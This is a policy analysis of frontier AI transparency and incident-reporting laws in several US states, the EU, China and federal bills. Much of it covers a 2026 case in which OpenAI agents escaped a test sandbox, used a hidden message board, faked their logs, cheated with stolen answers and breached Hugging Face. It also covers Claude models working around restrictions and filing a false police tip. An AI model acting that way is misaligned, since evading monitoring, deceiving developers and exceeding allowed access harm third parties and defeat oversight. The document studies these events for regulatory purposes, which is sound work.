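A developer must publish a model report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In Illinois, the report must include the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, along with a way for the public to contact the company. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can include all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and list any other steps they took under the framework.

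The EU's report is due before the model goes on the market and must cover more. According to METR, it must describe the model's architecture and capabilities, document how the developer identified and analysed each risk, detail the safeguards, and justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 of the Code also requires the developer to state what conditions would invalidate that justification, how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

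Suppose tests show that a model gives a novice some help in making a pathogen. In California, the developer can summarize the test, report the result and name the outside evaluator who checked it. That report would be complete even if it didn't explain why the company thought the result was good enough. In the EU, the developer has to give its reasons, and an official can then object that a safeguard is untested or that the margin for error is too small.

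The EU requirement is weaker than it appears because the Code lets each developer define its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk. A developer with lax criteria can truthfully report that its model meets them. The developer also sends its justification to the AI Office, and the public may see only a redacted summary or nothing. More people can read California's report, though it contains less information.

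The laws also differ on when a developer must update a report. In the US, the framework sets out how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. In the EU, a developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds. The Code says this could happen, for example, when a model gets access to additional tools. The EU rule depends on what the model can do, but under both rules the company is the first to judge whether an update is needed.

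### The incident report

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. They are death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, death or injury following unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Only the last can be reportable before any harm has occurred. The EU's list is longer and sets a separate deadline for each kind of harm:

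- Two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A developer whose frontier model weights are stolen has five days to tell the EU AI Office. SB 53 requires a report only once the theft has led to death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

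A developer's deadline also depends on when the reporting period starts. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Suppose a company finds logs on 1 March that give it good reason to think a model has deceived its monitors, and an investigation confirms this on 11 March. The Illinois report is due on 4 March. If the company dates its discovery from the end of the investigation, the California report is due on 26 March.

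The state reports are brief. Under SB 53, a developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in plain terms and notes whether it involved internal use. In the EU, a developer with an unresolved incident must file an intermediate report at least every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must analyse the root cause and set out corrective measures. The difference matters if other developers are meant to learn from a failure, because the cause is rarely clear in the first few days. OpenAI's disclosure of a breach in July 2026 also showed that these definitions can be hard to apply to a real event.

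### Duties in China and under securities law

China's main filing duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the regulator expects both before a model's public launch, so the duty works more like a licence than like California's report. The assessment focuses on illegal or politically sensitive output, training data, discrimination and privacy, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI or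 use it internally without offering it to the public in China.

Securities law also requires disclosure. A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States, such as Alphabet or Meta, files annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must report certain events on a Form 8-K within four business days. Since December 2023, those events have included any cybersecurity incident the company determines to be material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. These filings are public and cover the whole business, so they may mention a delayed product or a government investigation that no AI law requires a developer to report. But the disclosure rules are based on what matters to investors, so a company may never have to tell them that its model could help someone make a pathogen, unless this threatens its finances.

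### Internal use

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use can be riskier than a public release. Customers get a model with filters and training to refuse harmful requests, while staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. A chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, but an internal research system may be able to edit the company's code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. The developer can also use the internal system to design the next model, so choices that no outsider sees affect the models later released to the public.

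The paper mainly argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. When a company releases a model, overseers can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the company chooses to report. They have no such sources for models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an agency needs to know a system's size and capabilities to establish that the law covers it, but can compel a company to reveal them only once the law applies.

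An agency has the most trouble telling whether the law covers a developer that nobody has heard of. But very few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and most of them are famous, so the agency can usually guess whom the law covers, though it has a harder time guessing what those companies are running.

California and New York require large developers to submit a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months. California's Office of Emergency Services can agree to a different schedule. In Illinois, the summaries go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In all three states, the summaries are confidential and based on the company's own assessments.

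Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, starts using it internally for research in February and releases it in June. The public model report is due in June, but California should receive a summary covering the internal use by about April, two months before anyone outside the company could otherwise know the model existed. No other provision in the state laws applies to such a model so early unless something goes wrong.

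But the summary may contain very little. Kwon and Casper point out that the statutes require summaries but not the underlying test data, and that neither California nor New York has a way to check whether the summaries are accurate. A filing could discuss the risks of internal models in general without naming one. The same statutes require a framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could mean the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its output.

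Internal systems also change between filings. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools in February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company can regard each change as too small to need a new disclosure. The next quarterly summary describes the system at one moment and may miss how it changed.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register by filing a statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years. Illinois has a similar requirement with annual renewal, while California has none. Registration helps an agency identify developers it might have overlooked, but not the systems they run. To cover those, a law would need to create a register of models, listing each one above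 a certain size and when its internal use began.

The EU comes closest to this. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the threshold for systemic risk, so notice can be due during training. It is less clear what a company must disclose if it never sells the model. Kwon and Casper observe that the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market, which would leave the AI Office with little information about internal systems beyond the high-level framework. They also cite Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act counts a company's own use as putting a system into service. If that reading is right, which nobody has yet tested in court, the duty to file a model report should apply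 to many internal models too.

### Reports on the automation of AI research

ARI proposes a separate set of disclosures on how far developers have automated their own research, for three reasons. First, automated research could speed up progress in every other dangerous capability, perhaps faster than regulators can revise their standards. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so the need for disclosure increases as fewer people can provide it. Third, experts disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI will lead to runaway progress or stall, and most of the evidence is held by companies with a commercial reason to keep it private.

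The plan is modeled on securities law. Each covered developer would file a report every quarter, like a company's 10-Q, and another, like an 8-K, within four business days of discovering a material change in automation. The rules would cover developers that have used, or started to use, 10^26 operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. There is no revenue test, so a developer that meets these thresholds would have to file even if it had nothing on sale.

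The reports would rely on quantities an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the systems had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output a person examined, and whether human review met a set test of meaningful oversight. The criteria are whether people can intervene before the work enters the research pipeline, whether they have the information to judge it, and whether the work arrives slowly enough for them to assess.

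The review rate may be the most useful of these figures. If AI systems write 10,000 pieces of research code a week and a team can properly examine 2,000, the review rate is 20%. If output grows to 100,000 and the team stays the same size, the rate falls to 2%. The quarterly report would show this fall even if nobody had decided to weaken oversight and no safety test result had worsened. The computing share is a poorer guide because it measures how much work runs without people, not how much faster the research is going.

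Under the plan, most of the content would stay confidential, with public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight. Later rules would define the subcategories and how to measure them. The definition of a material change is important because a company whose automation grows slightly every week might never think any single week required a filing.

### The federal proposals

The broadest of several disclosure bills before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create national versions of all four documents, with the Department of Commerce as the main recipient, and it goes further than the states in several places. Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally,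 even if that use would not be extensive. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt, and developers would have 72 hours to report it.

The FRONTIER Act would also change who counts as a large developer. A company would qualify if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million and several billion dollars of investment would be in the bill's upper tier, but it is not in the upper tier of the state laws. This is a sensible way to reach companies that use their best models internally and have little to sell. The bill's register would record a developer's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models.

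The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is much narrower as a disclosure law. Its main purpose is to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Developers would also have 15 days to report incidents to the department, except those that occur during red-teaming or other structured tests. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, that the operator offers to others, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would therefore not cover an unreleased model, even a dangerous one.

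The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would require the most detailed disclosures, as developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But Kwon and Casper note that an official must know a system exists before asking for it, and that the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the company. The department could therefore get every detail of a model it had heard about and remain unaware of others. Anthropic's draft bill would rely on an independent evaluator instead.

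None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the rewrite would expand incident reports and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. That would bring something like ARI's idea into a leading bill, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The AI Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee, and its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

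Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor will need to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to push for rules on frontier models, but warns that a Republican president makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

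### Whether federal law would override the states

State duties stand unless Congress overrides them by law or a court strikes them down. The Trump administration has tried to limit them without Congress. Its December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2025, before the order, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

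Technology companies want a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers all state AI laws, of which there were 131 in 2025 alone, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of developers.

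As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the bill has no time limit. It does not define "new", so whether it covers existing state laws is open to dispute. However, Saxena reports that Trahan's office said federal law would replace the frontier laws in all three states.

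Trahan's rewrite would replace this with a floor, leaving stronger state laws in force and displacing weaker ones, according to a summary she released on 19 November. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. If the bill kept its 72-hour deadline, it would displace California's 15-day deadline, while New York and Illinois already require reports within 72 hours. A state law with a 48-hour deadline but a shorter list of incidents would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another, so someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions.

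ARI avoids some of this by leaving the state laws in place. A company that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy a state duty covering the same conduct, if the federal duty was at least as protective. States could still require more. Lieu would also accept federal minimum requirements but opposes a federal limit on what states can require. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws.

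The case for a single set of disclosure rules is fairly good, because four agencies reading versions of the same report learn little more than one would. The case for barring states from requiring more than federal law does is weaker, because the federal duties might turn out to require too little, and a state that tries a shorter deadline or a register of internal models produces evidence that Congress could use later.

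### Which decisions the duties reach

Most of what developers must disclose is either a test result or a general procedure. A framework describes how the company decides whether to release a model, but not what its managers decided in a particular case or who disagreed. The California Legislature acknowledged a similar limit in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), writing that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

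Some instruments require developers to disclose individual decisions. The EU's model report covers the decision to release a model and the reasons for it. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, which is useful when a company weakens a commitment shortly before a release that would have broken it. SB 53 lets the company judge whether a change is material, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write the criteria.

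The FRONTIER Act would also cover a decision to reject advice. An outside verifier would assess each of the largest developers at least every six months and could recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about them. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was enough, and the opinion would go to Commerce. An official could compare the advice with the response, and so come closer to seeing the decision itself than under any of the state laws. Under ARI's plan, if a jump in automation triggered safety measures in a developer's framework, the developer would report which ones.

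Decisions that leave nothing to report are harder for disclosure laws to cover. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires a developer to list the tests it considered and did not run, the safeguards it dropped, or the staff it moved from safety work to a product launch. As in Dye's model of disclosure, outsiders can infer little from a missing result when they do not know whether the evidence exists. A company that releases a model instead of spending another month testing whether it could help users work with pathogens can file a complete model report in California without disclosing that decision.

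## An incident the reporting laws did not clearly cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do either. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew, and when

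Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. Axios reported the June alert in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an AI agent using an unauthorized message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to agents using the message board and let the test continue |
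| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, repairs the affected service and later resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | The agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face breach |
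| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

OpenAI staff had therefore seen signs of trouble at least twice before the intrusion. Some people at OpenAI had the information, but the company says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI concedes in its summary that early signals "should have" led to a faster response. Its technical report, as quoted by Axios, uses the weaker "could have".

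Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it. Citing a conference talk by OpenAI staff, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Fifteen state attorneys general were harsher in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They wrote that OpenAI worked out its responsibility only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

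The public learned the rest in stages. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). A few days later Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement (Forlini, 2026). The August reports were much longer, with 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from METR and Redwood (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had not mentioned the May sighting in its July statement (OpenAI, 2026) or the updates to it.

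### Three categories that require harm

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, so from January 2027 the question will arise in three states of whether that definition covers an event like this one.

Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a single injury after a loss of control to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI lost control, in the ordinary sense, of its agents for several days, but the agents injured nobody and the known financial damage was small.

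Requiring reports only when an incident causes harm has some advantages. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, and the agency does not have to read about every software fault. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a government will probably hear about 50 deaths without a filing. Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that a law limited to such disasters gives officials little information they would not already have.

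### The deception category

The remaining category can apply before anyone suffers harm. It covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also do so "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the breach in July, a month before the detailed reports appeared, and concluded that it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report anything.

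They saw arguments both ways on deception. The models got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deceiving the company that set it. But they may have been using every means available to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The August evidence makes deception easier to argue. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. A false log is a fairly clear case of deception, but the law also requires that the deception served to subvert controls or monitoring, so it still matters whom the false entries were meant to fool.

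The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. The company designed the test to measure how well its models could hack within a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the test was not meant to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The exception is even less likely to cover the events of May, because OpenAI's timeline places the first unauthorized message in a training run.

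Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that hacking ability makes an AI agent's actions more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models. An intrusion with no injuries and limited costs falls far short of 50 deaths. But OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Having said this publicly, the company will find it awkward to argue that the event showed no material increase in risk. It could reply that the breach revealed a danger that already existed, since the law does not state what the increase should be measured against.

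A company has to report only if every condition is met, so a report is less likely than any one condition suggests. Suppose a company's lawyers think there is a 70% chance that a court would find deception, a 70% chance that it would reject the evaluation exception and a 40% chance that it would find materially increased catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the company had to report is only about 20% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.20). These percentages are invented, but a company that would rather not report could reach a similar answer in good faith.

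### Firmer readings of the same law

Others were more certain than the lawyers that no report was due. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That description omits the law's deception category and treats an exception for tests designed to provoke deception as if it covered safety tests in general. Politico also reported that the breach fell outside the existing rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

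The most important reading of the law came from the agency that would have received the report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke two weeks before the public learned about the falsified logs. His view does not bind a court, and the Attorney General enforces the law. But a developer that has a similar incident next year can still cite the agency's answer as a reason not to file a report.

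Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached the law's thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. With thresholds this high, an agency that receives no reports in a year cannot tell whether there were no dangerous incidents or companies decided that none of theirs qualified.

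### What a report would have contained

Suppose the breach had qualified, and OpenAI had dated its discovery from 20 July, when it made the connection to Hugging Face. California would have been entitled to a report by 4 August. A short filing could have met the requirements:

- **Date:** 11 to 19 July 2026.
- **Why it qualifies:** models deceived their developer and got around its controls in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.
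- **Description:** models under evaluation gained internet access without permission and entered another company's systems.
- **Internal use:** yes.

OpenAI had already told the public most of this on 21 July. A report to the state would also have been confidential, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature. A duty to report would mainly have guaranteed a minimum of disclosure, which OpenAI exceeded voluntarily, so it would matter more with a company that preferred to say nothing.

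Arnold and Llerena list the questions such a filing would leave open, several of them taken from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. They ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures the models were under, and how much their safeguards differed from those on public models. They also ask how long detection took, whether staff had already seen similar behaviour, and what OpenAI would change before resuming testing.

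OpenAI answered many of these questions in August. On the pressures, it disclosed that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. On safeguards, it reported that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the same test with ChatGPT's normal setup. The monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

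These answers help anyone deciding how worried to be about the next model, and California would not have required OpenAI to give any of them. However, OpenAI chose when to give them and what to leave out. It also restricted what the outside investigators could examine, so it is still largely unclear whether its managers responded properly to the warnings.

The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to preserve records that would show what people at the company decided, whereas SB 53's incident report describes only the event. In their letter, they listed 11 categories of records, including those on internal reviews, earlier intrusions, and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. They relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws instead of an AI disclosure law.

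### Anthropic's unintended actions

A second disclosure, three months later, concerned less dramatic events. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that, during both evaluations and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

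In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

SB 53 fits this case even less well than it fits the Hugging Face breach. The tip hurt nobody and had no obvious connection to catastrophic risk. Any deception in the tip itself was aimed at the police, and the law covers only deception of the developer.

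A shorter reporting deadline would not have led to earlier detection either. The deadlines in California and Illinois start only once the developer has found signs of an incident, so a developer that does not look for incidents can take months to find one and still report on time. Only a duty to monitor models would shorten the time before detection.

### Better triggers for a report

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on how much an event could teach the government or the public about AI risks. They suggest counting information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that is evidence of failed safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but not necessary. They reason that a company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether risk has increased, until someone investigates.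 The current law makes these conclusions a condition of reporting, even though a report is supposed to help officials reach them.

A reporting trigger based on surprise could catch dangers that legislators didn't think to list, but it is hard to enforce. Whether an event is surprising depends on what the company expected, and a company that expects its models to misbehave would have less to report. Expectations also change quickly. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so officials would learn little from another ordinary case of cheating.

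A failed safeguard is easier to check. If a test environment is supposed to have no internet access and a model reaches the internet, the safeguard has failed, regardless of what the model intended or its developer expected. If such failures triggered a report, OpenAI would have had to disclose what its team saw in late May. Even with a 15-day deadline, the report would have reached California by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

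It is less certain that a report in June would have prevented the breach. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, and the agency may not have recognised the danger. The report might have helped more inside OpenAI, because somebody would have had to write down what the team had seen, and a senior person would probably have read it before 5 July. The information could then have reached the leaders who later resumed testing without knowing about the message board. But the on-call staff who looked into the June alert knew about the board and still let the test continue, so better-informed managers might have done the same.

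Minor safeguard failures are common, and a law that covered every one could overwhelm a small agency with reports. Arnold and Llerena would keep the initial requirement light. When a quick report would interfere with stopping an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem, or sooner if officials asked. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which the law could let companies anonymize and combine. The false police tip would suit a periodic report, but a model breaking into another company should require immediate notice.

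They also want coverage to extend to unreleased models, where both the Hugging Face breach and part of Anthropic's disclosure began. SB 53's incident rules do not exclude these models, but the law requires the fullest disclosures at release. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the breach was running with reduced safeguards and was never meant for release.

Finally, Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to write and revise the detailed rules, and power to investigate. The agency could add a new kind of incident after the first example, drop one that had become routine, and demand details that nobody had thought to require in advance. Without rulemaking power, California has to wait for its legislature to change the definition of a critical safety incident, which is still the same almost five months after the breach.

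### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The monitoring duty would go beyond anything in the state laws, and it addresses the late detection seen in both cases.

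However, OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The table applies this definition, the existing law and a failed-safeguard trigger to four events. One is a separate escape that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Apart from the state's answer on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings.

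| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | Failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, late May | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Unclear; the state says no | Yes | Yes |
| Another OpenAI model posts to GitHub | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Claude sends police a false tip | No | No | If it got around a restriction |

OpenAI's version would have covered the breach but probably not the warning signs. It would also leave out damage inside the developer's own systems. Axios reports that during the same episode, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. This access may be a more worrying sign of lost control than a leak of another company's data, but it involves no third party. The federal FRONTIER Act would cover it more easily because it makes any loss of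 control reportable, even if nobody is harmed.

Most of the objections The Next Web collected concerned OpenAI's motives. The company had opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, found its new account of that history "a little funny". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a cynical reading of OpenAI's wider response, in which the company gets to advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules.

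These are reasons to distrust the source of the proposal, but they have little bearing on whether the amendment would work. Calvin himself welcomed the specific request, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. The narrow definition is a better reason for doubt, since the company that proposed it would also have to report under it.

### California's response

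OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and legislators did not change the definition. Newsom signed two related laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law widened the list of incidents a developer must report.

On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that these were to include a definition of critical safety incident that covers loss-of-control events "such as the Hugging Face attack". The order also sought proposals for evaluators based inside AI companies and for an emergency shutdown mechanism, which had been part of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. On 23 September he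 named four outside experts to advise on the work. At the end of September the reporting law itself had not changed, so the same wording would have applied to another incident like OpenAI's.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time to report many events, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face, so that staff could focus on containing the damage. A 48-hour deadline would still let staff do that if the first report can be brief. Widening the definition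 of a reportable incident matters more than shortening the deadline, because on the state's reading of the current definition, OpenAI had no deadline to meet.

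## Who receives the information and what they can do with it

In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review each report. What happens next depends on who else may read the report and whether any of them can act on it. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have different rules on both points.

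### Four recipients

Cal OES's page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, places the reporting portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers use the portal to report incidents and submit quarterly summaries on internal use. The public can also report incidents there, but the office only has to review those from developers.

Under section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries. The section exempts those summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. The office or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity,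 public safety or national security. The section contains no similar permission for the internal-use summaries. Even legislators may get redacted copies of an incident report, according to CalMatters.

The section does not let the office demand more detail or stop a test. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Starting in January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. The first report might not mention the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reported that an official from the office told legislators in August that the breach did not meet the law's threshold.

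New York's recipient has more authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services as having broad powers to write and enforce rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the law creates an oversight office within the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT may pass both incident reports and internal-use assessments to other government authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, so New York can share more than California can. DIGIT will also publish an annual report that summarizes incidents, comments on the safety of frontier models and recommends changes to the law.

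In Illinois, incident reports go to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General, but only the agency receives the confidential internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about internal use, and they single out Illinois. They expect that information to matter most for national security, where the federal government has the expertise and legal authority. An Illinois official who read about an alarming internal model might therefore be unable to alert the people best placed to respond.

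None of the three states requires an agency's approval before a release. The EU's AI Office has powers closer to this. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Officials must protect trade secrets, but Article 78(5) lets them share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Office may soon hold information useful to American public safety. If a US federal regulator had such an agreement, the AI Office could give it information that Illinois was unable to share with the federal government.

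### Staff and expertise

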